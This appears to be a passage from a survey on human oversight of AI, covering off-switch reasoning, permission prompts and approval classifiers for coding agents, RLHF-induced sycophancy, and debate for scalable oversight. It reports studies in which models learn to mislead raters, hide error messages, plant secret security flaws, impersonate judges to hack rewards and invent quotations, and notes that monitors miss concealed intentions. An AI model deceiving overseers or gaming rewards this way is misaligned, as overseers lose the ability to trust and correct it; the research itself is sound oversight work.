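These values depend on the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of harm is 40%, but the robot estimates it at 1%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot values deferring at 9.9 − 10.1 × 0.05 ≈ 9.4 and acting at 9.7, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 5.3. Because the robot doesn't ask, it also never learns of its error from the person. A car certain that people want a high mean speed would block the on-ramp for the same reason.

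Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and they leave the effects of a wrong model to later work. They recommend representing uncertainty about the objective accurately, and inverse reward design is one way to derive that uncertainty from a written reward. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The paper also raises the possibility of designing prior beliefs that favour deferring, but leaves the question open.

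Making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. Extra uncertainty also has to cover the part of the objective that is wrong. A car that is unsure how much people value speed over comfort may still give no weight to the people waiting on the ramp.

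Another reply is to make some queries independent of the robot's confidence. Plaut's algorithm queries the mentor at random moments as well as in unfamiliar situations, so the mentor eventually corrects even a policy with a high weight. In deployment, developers can go further and enforce the request for approval in software outside the model, so that the agent has to wait for an answer even if it calculates that asking has no value.

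### Coding agents that ask for permission

The most widely used learners that ask before acting are coding agents, language models that read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and requests permission to act outside it. *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. For a long time, Anthropic's Claude Code asked before running most commands.

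Users nearly always say yes. An undated engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share of accepted prompts at 93%. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it was 97%. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.
- 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.
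- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which allows almost anything.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command starting with "python". They argue that frequent prompts make security worse because frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions.

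Experience seems to change how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The rate of interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may be moving from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong, as a robot's operator does.

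### How many dangerous commands people catch

People who approve nearly all commands may still be paying attention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of them. To measure attention, someone has to insert a command that users ought to reject.

Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt partway through a coding session. The command would not run if approved, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester rejected a command that the classifier had allowed.

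The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline may reflect *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading what they approve, but it could also arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs. People are therefore probably more careful with their own work than the study suggests. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making automatic approval the default.

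Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect changes of mind or matters of taste. Still, a plan describes the agent's next steps in terms that users can compare with what they wanted, while a shell command often requires technical knowledge to interpret. Users may think more carefully about fewer, larger questions, though a harmless plan can still lead to a harmful command.

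### Leaving approvals to a classifier

Both companies now let a second model answer most requests for approval. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four rejections, so only three reached a person. On artificial test cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of actions in which hidden instructions had hijacked the agent.

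Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made this mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced it as the default for most of its Claude apps.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Like the robot in the off-switch game, the classifier has to estimate what a person wants, in this case from a few words.

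The worked example from that game suggests why developers accept such mistakes. Suppose a person rejects 3% of good actions, as Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests, and lets through 86.4% of bad ones, as the testers did. Deferring to this person is worth

0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20 ≈ −1.1

which is worse than stopping. Deferring to a classifier that blocks 0.4% of good actions and 89% of bad ones is worth about 5.1. The payoffs are invented and the rates come from different groups, but the comparison shows how little an inattentive person adds.

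Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures exclude unflagged sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

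### Keeping violations below a chosen rate

None of these classifiers comes with a guarantee. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that keeps an agent's rate of violations close to a target α chosen by its developers. At each step the agent gives every possible action a score U for usefulness. One of the options is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, also score each action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from those they gave the baseline. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

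U − λ × (total difference from the baseline)

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. After each step, the method observes a loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and sets

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. One violation therefore cancels out 19 safe steps, which balances at one violation in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that after t steps the average loss is at most

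α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/t

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_safe is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. If λ₀ = 0, λ_safe = 3 and η = 0.3, the excess over the target is at most 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and had secret instructions to put a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing only four random files from the project.

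| Method | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets but made the agent much less useful. An overseer that could recognise every flaw would choose the thorough solution in the 45% of cases where it had no flaws and the minimal one otherwise. It would then solve about 0.45 × 29% + 0.55 × 12% ≈ 20% of the problems without introducing flaws, assuming that flaws don't affect whether a solution works. The guarantee holds even with a poor overseer, because the agent can always fall back on the baseline, but a poor overseer makes it do so too often. The agent lost less usefulness in a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations. With a target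 of 15%, it committed violations at a rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the method, and earned about the same reward.

The guarantee depends on finding out whether each action did harm. In the software test, the experimenters knew which solutions contained a flaw, but outside a test, somebody has to notice the harm. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in this feedback do limited damage, but systematic blind spots are more serious. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers noticed violations at that rate, a target violation rate of 5% would allow a true rate of up to 0.05/0.136, or about 37%.

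The baseline must also be safe. That is a reasonable assumption for a coding agent that can wait for an answer, but not for a car that stops in a motorway lane. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls the long-run rate of violations. With a target of one violation in 1,000 steps, an agent that ran exactly that risk at every step would have only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. The method also becomes more cautious only after a violation, which is too late if the first one is irreparable.

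## When mistaken human judgements become the objective

A reviewer who misses a violation lets one bad action through, but the same mistake does more damage if a system trains on the reviewer's verdicts, because training reinforces whatever the reviewer wrongly approves. In RLHF, the reward model is a proxy reward. If people reliably approve of answers that serve them badly, the highest-scoring policy will give such answers, and the objective is as misspecified as a reward for mean speed.

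### Random and systematic error

Suppose raters compare a good answer with a worse one, and each rater picks the worse one by accident 20% of the time. The accidents cancel out as comparisons accumulate. Now suppose that the worse answer flatters the user and 70% of raters prefer it. Collecting more comparisons then only confirms the mistake:

| Comparisons | Chance that the majority picks the worse answer, with 20% random error | The same chance, if 70% prefer the flattering answer |
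|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 92% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 99.999% |

The Bradley–Terry model converts these shares into rewards. With random error, the good answer gets a higher reward, by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With the shared preference, the flattering answer gets a higher reward, by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Collecting more comparisons only gives the developers a more precise estimate of this wrong reward, with a margin of error of about 0.43 either way after 100 comparisons and about 0.04 after 10,000.

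Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This kind of allowance can't correct a mistaken preference that people share, because their comparisons look the same whether or not the preference is mistaken.

### How training enlarges a bias

Agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good judgement is called *sycophancy*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias among raters turns into a stronger bias in the model. In RLHF with a KL penalty, the ideal policy takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by

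e^(βr)

before rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take a model that gives the flattering answer half the time, and the reward lead of 0.85 from above. At β = 1 the trained model flatters 70% of the time, at β = 2 about 84%, and at β = 5 about 99%. A preference that three raters in ten did not share has become nearly universal behaviour.

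Training does not always increase agreement, even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. With unlimited data, a reward model that fits the raters' choices, and weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth. The log-odds are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and training reduces agreement. A few cases in which raters firmly reject a false answer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Under stronger optimisation, the result depends more on the few answers with the highest rewards, and the direction can reverse.

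To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses then made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average over all questions could easily conclude that the reward models score corrections above agreement.

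They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.85 would bring flattery back to its starting rate of 50%. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested this in practice. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a *false* belief.

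### Wrong answers that people approved

Models can earn undeserved approval in ways other than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

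For the reading task, the experimenters trained with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

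| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In one setting, raters ended up wrong more often than chance, which random mistakes alone would not produce. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Between 71% and 90% of raters did worse on the trained model, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people weren't responsible.

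A control run replaced the original training reward with true correctness. On 160 of the 250 questions, the new models were right more often, approval rose slightly or fell, and raters accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. This suggests that the original reward caused the larger increase in accepted wrong answers, though outside a test nobody has the correct answers to train on.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how much the main result shows about ordinary RLHF. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When the model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot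 recognise it, training can only improve the score by making answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, but it also did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because people often lack the time to check a long source.

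The raters did become worse at judging these particular models, but the critique undermines the claim that *standard* RLHF has this effect. The critique applies less to the programming result, because the reward there was based on real tests. However, that training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say that this has already happened in products that learn from their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) had trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for good ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so tests on typical users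 would probably miss the problem.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a common situation. People who rate an AI agent often see its report or its log, but not everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such raters. They assume that the rater considers every history that could have produced what is on the screen, and values the behaviour at

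apparent value = Σ (rater's probability for a history × true value of that history)

With enough comparisons, standard RLHF finds the policy with the highest *apparent* value.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second software package, which works half the time. The result is worth 11 if both installations work and −4 if the second one fails. The assistant can suppress error messages, but the user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5. It can also stop after the driver, which is worth 1.

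After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver is in place. A rater reading it can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, they will value the log at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, although the true value is −5.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try the second installation and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try it and hide any error | 3.0 | **4.5** |
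| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater in this example already assigns a 50% chance to a concealed failure, but showing errors would look better only if that probability exceeded 5/6, or about 83%.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different mistake. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure values stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying the installation with errors visible has a true and apparent value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and hiding the errors looks slightly worse. RLHF therefore favors the open attempt, and the assistant tries an installation that will probably fail in order to show the rater that it isn't hiding a failure.

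Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors *deceptive inflation*, where a policy looks better than the best one because the rater overestimates it more. The pointless installation is *overjustification*, where a policy gives up true value so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these, compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would not have chosen. The proof doesn't assume that the policy intends to deceive.

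If developers knew exactly what raters saw and believed, they could build this into the reward model. Doing so led to the best policy in three of four small tests, which used calculated choices in place of real raters. In the other test, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not error messages were suppressed, so the comparisons could not show which the user preferred.

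### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

An update to ChatGPT usually combines several changes that staff have tested separately. This one was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the exact contribution of the thumbs signal is unknown. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*,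 thinks a reward model trained on the ratings was probably too easy to over-optimise.

Before the launch, the evidence looked like this:

| Check | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| A/B tests, which compare versions on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | Given as the reason to launch |
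| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some found the behaviour slightly "off" | Overruled |
| Launch tests for sycophancy | None existed | None |

The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that research was part of the launch process. Managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease.

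Lambert attributes the choice to a professional habit of trusting what can be measured. With perhaps hundreds of measurements, it is easy to assume that they cover everything important. The A/B tests were also flawed because, along with users' preferences and usage, they counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that training rewarded. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would probably do well on such a test, so the good result was poor evidence that the update served them.

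The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effects, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

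OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It can now block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality. Previously, it had used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The company committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update.

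### Better-informed raters

Extra votes do not correct a shared mistake, so the raters need to know more or judge differently. The repaired reading experiment is encouraging because most of its improvement in accuracy appeared only once both models had the whole passage. But access is not enough, since the people in the original study also had the passage and, with three minutes to use it, still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. Using full information takes time, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow judgements based on everything that happened with many quick ones based on part of it. AI assistance might make careful judgements faster.

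It may also matter whose judgement developers collect. Lambert reports that John Schulman, a co-author of the over-optimisation study, has suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, but neither source tests the idea experimentally. A person who asks a question based on a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it, whereas an independent rater may not hold the misconception. However, independent raters would still share any error common in the population.

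### Judging after the outcome is known

Advice often looks good until somebody acts on it, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rater's judgement. An assistant advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a second model simulates what happens next before the rater gives a verdict. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the rater learns that it does not. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims about the product, so the assistant no longer earns a reward for making the rater more optimistic.

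Language models played the customers and raters during training. Afterwards, 200 people tried the resulting shopping assistants and rated the assistant straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product. The experimenters scored each decision as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

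| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. An A/B test based on those ratings would not have distinguished between the assistants.

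Shopping suits this method because a product either has a feature or lacks it, and a simulator with access to the specifications can check. The consequences of medical or career advice are harder to simulate and may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations. Delayed judgement also conflicts with MONA, which deliberately withholds later outcomes. Rewarding outcomes is safer when people can recognise a bad one and the learner cannot tamper with the evidence, but if people can judge each step and the result might fool them, it is safer to have them approve the steps.

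### Objections that can stop a release

OpenAI's new rule gives weight to testers' judgements, which never enter the reward. A tester's objection is separate from the button clicks that trained the model, so it can expose an error that the training signal and the A/B test share. The evidence for the rule is a single case, judged in hindsight. Nobody has reported how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, and a company that stopped every launch on a vague complaint would release very little. Lambert notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and that working out what is wrong with a model can be very hard.

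Testers also have to be able to notice the problem. Over a few conversations, they can notice excessive flattery even if they can't yet name it. They may not notice that a persuasively argued answer is wrong, and Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples by hand can be misled just as their raters can.

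## Helping people judge work they cannot easily check

A person who cannot judge a piece of work alone may be able to judge it with help. Someone who sees only the average speed on the motorway will approve of blocking the on-ramp, but if a critic mentions the cars queueing there, they can check. Confirming a problem often takes less skill than finding it. Most proposals therefore use an AI system to find possible problems and leave the verdict to a person, or to a weaker model standing in for one. The helper may also be wrong or misleading, so the test of a proposal is whether it makes verdicts more accurate, not whether people feel better informed.

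### Four kinds of help

A *critique* is a list of an answer's flaws, usually written by a language model. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers. In *partitioned supervision*, specialists who cannot solve the whole problem rule out answers that they know to be wrong. Each can supply a reward:

| Help | What the judge does | Training signal |
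|---|---|---|
| Critique | Rates an answer after reading its alleged flaws | The rating |
| Consultancy | Accepts or rejects the adviser's answer | A reward for the answer if the judge accepts it |
| Debate | Picks the more convincing side | A high reward for the winner and a low one for the loser |
| Partitioned supervision | Says whether the answer lies in their own field | A reward for avoiding the answers that specialists ruled out |

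Supporters of debate expect lies to be harder to defend than to refute, so they expect honest arguments to win when both sides are equally skilled. Researchers compare debate against a baseline called consultancy, which has no opponent. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where the model that wrote an answer also supplies the only argument for it.

AI-written critiques have a mixed record. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. Critic models also report problems that don't exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so better models do not clearly make flaws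 easier to find.

### What debate does for human judges

The largest recent test with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which collected 507 human judgements. Participants without expertise chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject and said how confident they were. One question asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the general topic, so the experimenters could see whether debate corrected mistakes or created them.

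| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| One person questions a single adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% | No |
| One person reads a debate, then answers a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Several people read a debate, then vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

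Guessing between two options gives 50%. Someone who knew 15% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57.5%, so 57.6% is a modest result. It means that 53 of the 92 people answered correctly, up from 38. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the final score is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence for improvement is stronger, but the group started below 50%, so even replacing some of its answers with coin tosses would have raised its score. The consultancy group did not start below 50%, so it could not have gained this way. The two groups' final scores differ by 8.9 points, which could easily be chance.

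The related question tested whether people had learned something general. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because people scored almost the same on the question that was debated. But the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the experiment does not settle whether the benefit transfers.

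Voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. When groups of two to four people discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. Weighting votes by confidence added little to a simple majority, since the difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which judgements to train on. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train on only these high-confidence judgements, but that would mean discarding nearly three quarters of the judgements, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

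### When an AI judge benefits

In large-scale training, the judge would usually be another model. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could add little.

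In panels of three identical AI models, a judge that alone had the correct answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone was wrong switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

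Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for these uneven results. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, a second copy says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

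| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | How often the judge checked the solution, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
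| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges often stopped checking the solution after a critic gave its opinion, and summarised that opinion instead. These critics were also no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it has more knowledge than the judge *and* the judge checks its claims. Both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, so the five pairings cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

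Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving an incorrect solution is the more important error to avoid in training, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and on the programming tasks neither did a second adviser in place of the critic.

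### Training on the results of debates

Better labels do not guarantee a better policy, because a policy can learn to exploit the remaining errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early attempt to train models to debate, using reading-comprehension questions. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% during training. Single advisers trained for comparison also became more persuasive, but mostly by repeating the same quotations.

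Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate protects a reward during longer training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that solved competition-style mathematics problems, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. Each training example worked as follows:

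1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the runs with and without a critic, the experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. When the correct answers supplied the reward, it reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge instead of the correct answers.

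The difference after the peak matters more, because with a critic developers would not have to guess when to stop. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising, as happened with the frozen reward models of Gao and colleagues.

Transcripts show that without the critic, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop this impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

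The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. They think debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way. A prompt asking the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the critic was rewarded only for disagreeing.

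In another test, they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply did not improve accuracy, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals.

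In one failed alternative, the judge compared two solutions, as people usually do in RLHF, and the policy hacked the reward faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critics learned to exploit the judge. They suspect the results differed because that experiment used easier problems, nearly all of which the starting model could already solve.

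### Letting the advisers agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets two strong models that disagree change their answers, whereas debaters have to defend their side even after hearing a better argument. The models look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step on which their answers depend, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five rounds, a weak model reads the discussion and decides.

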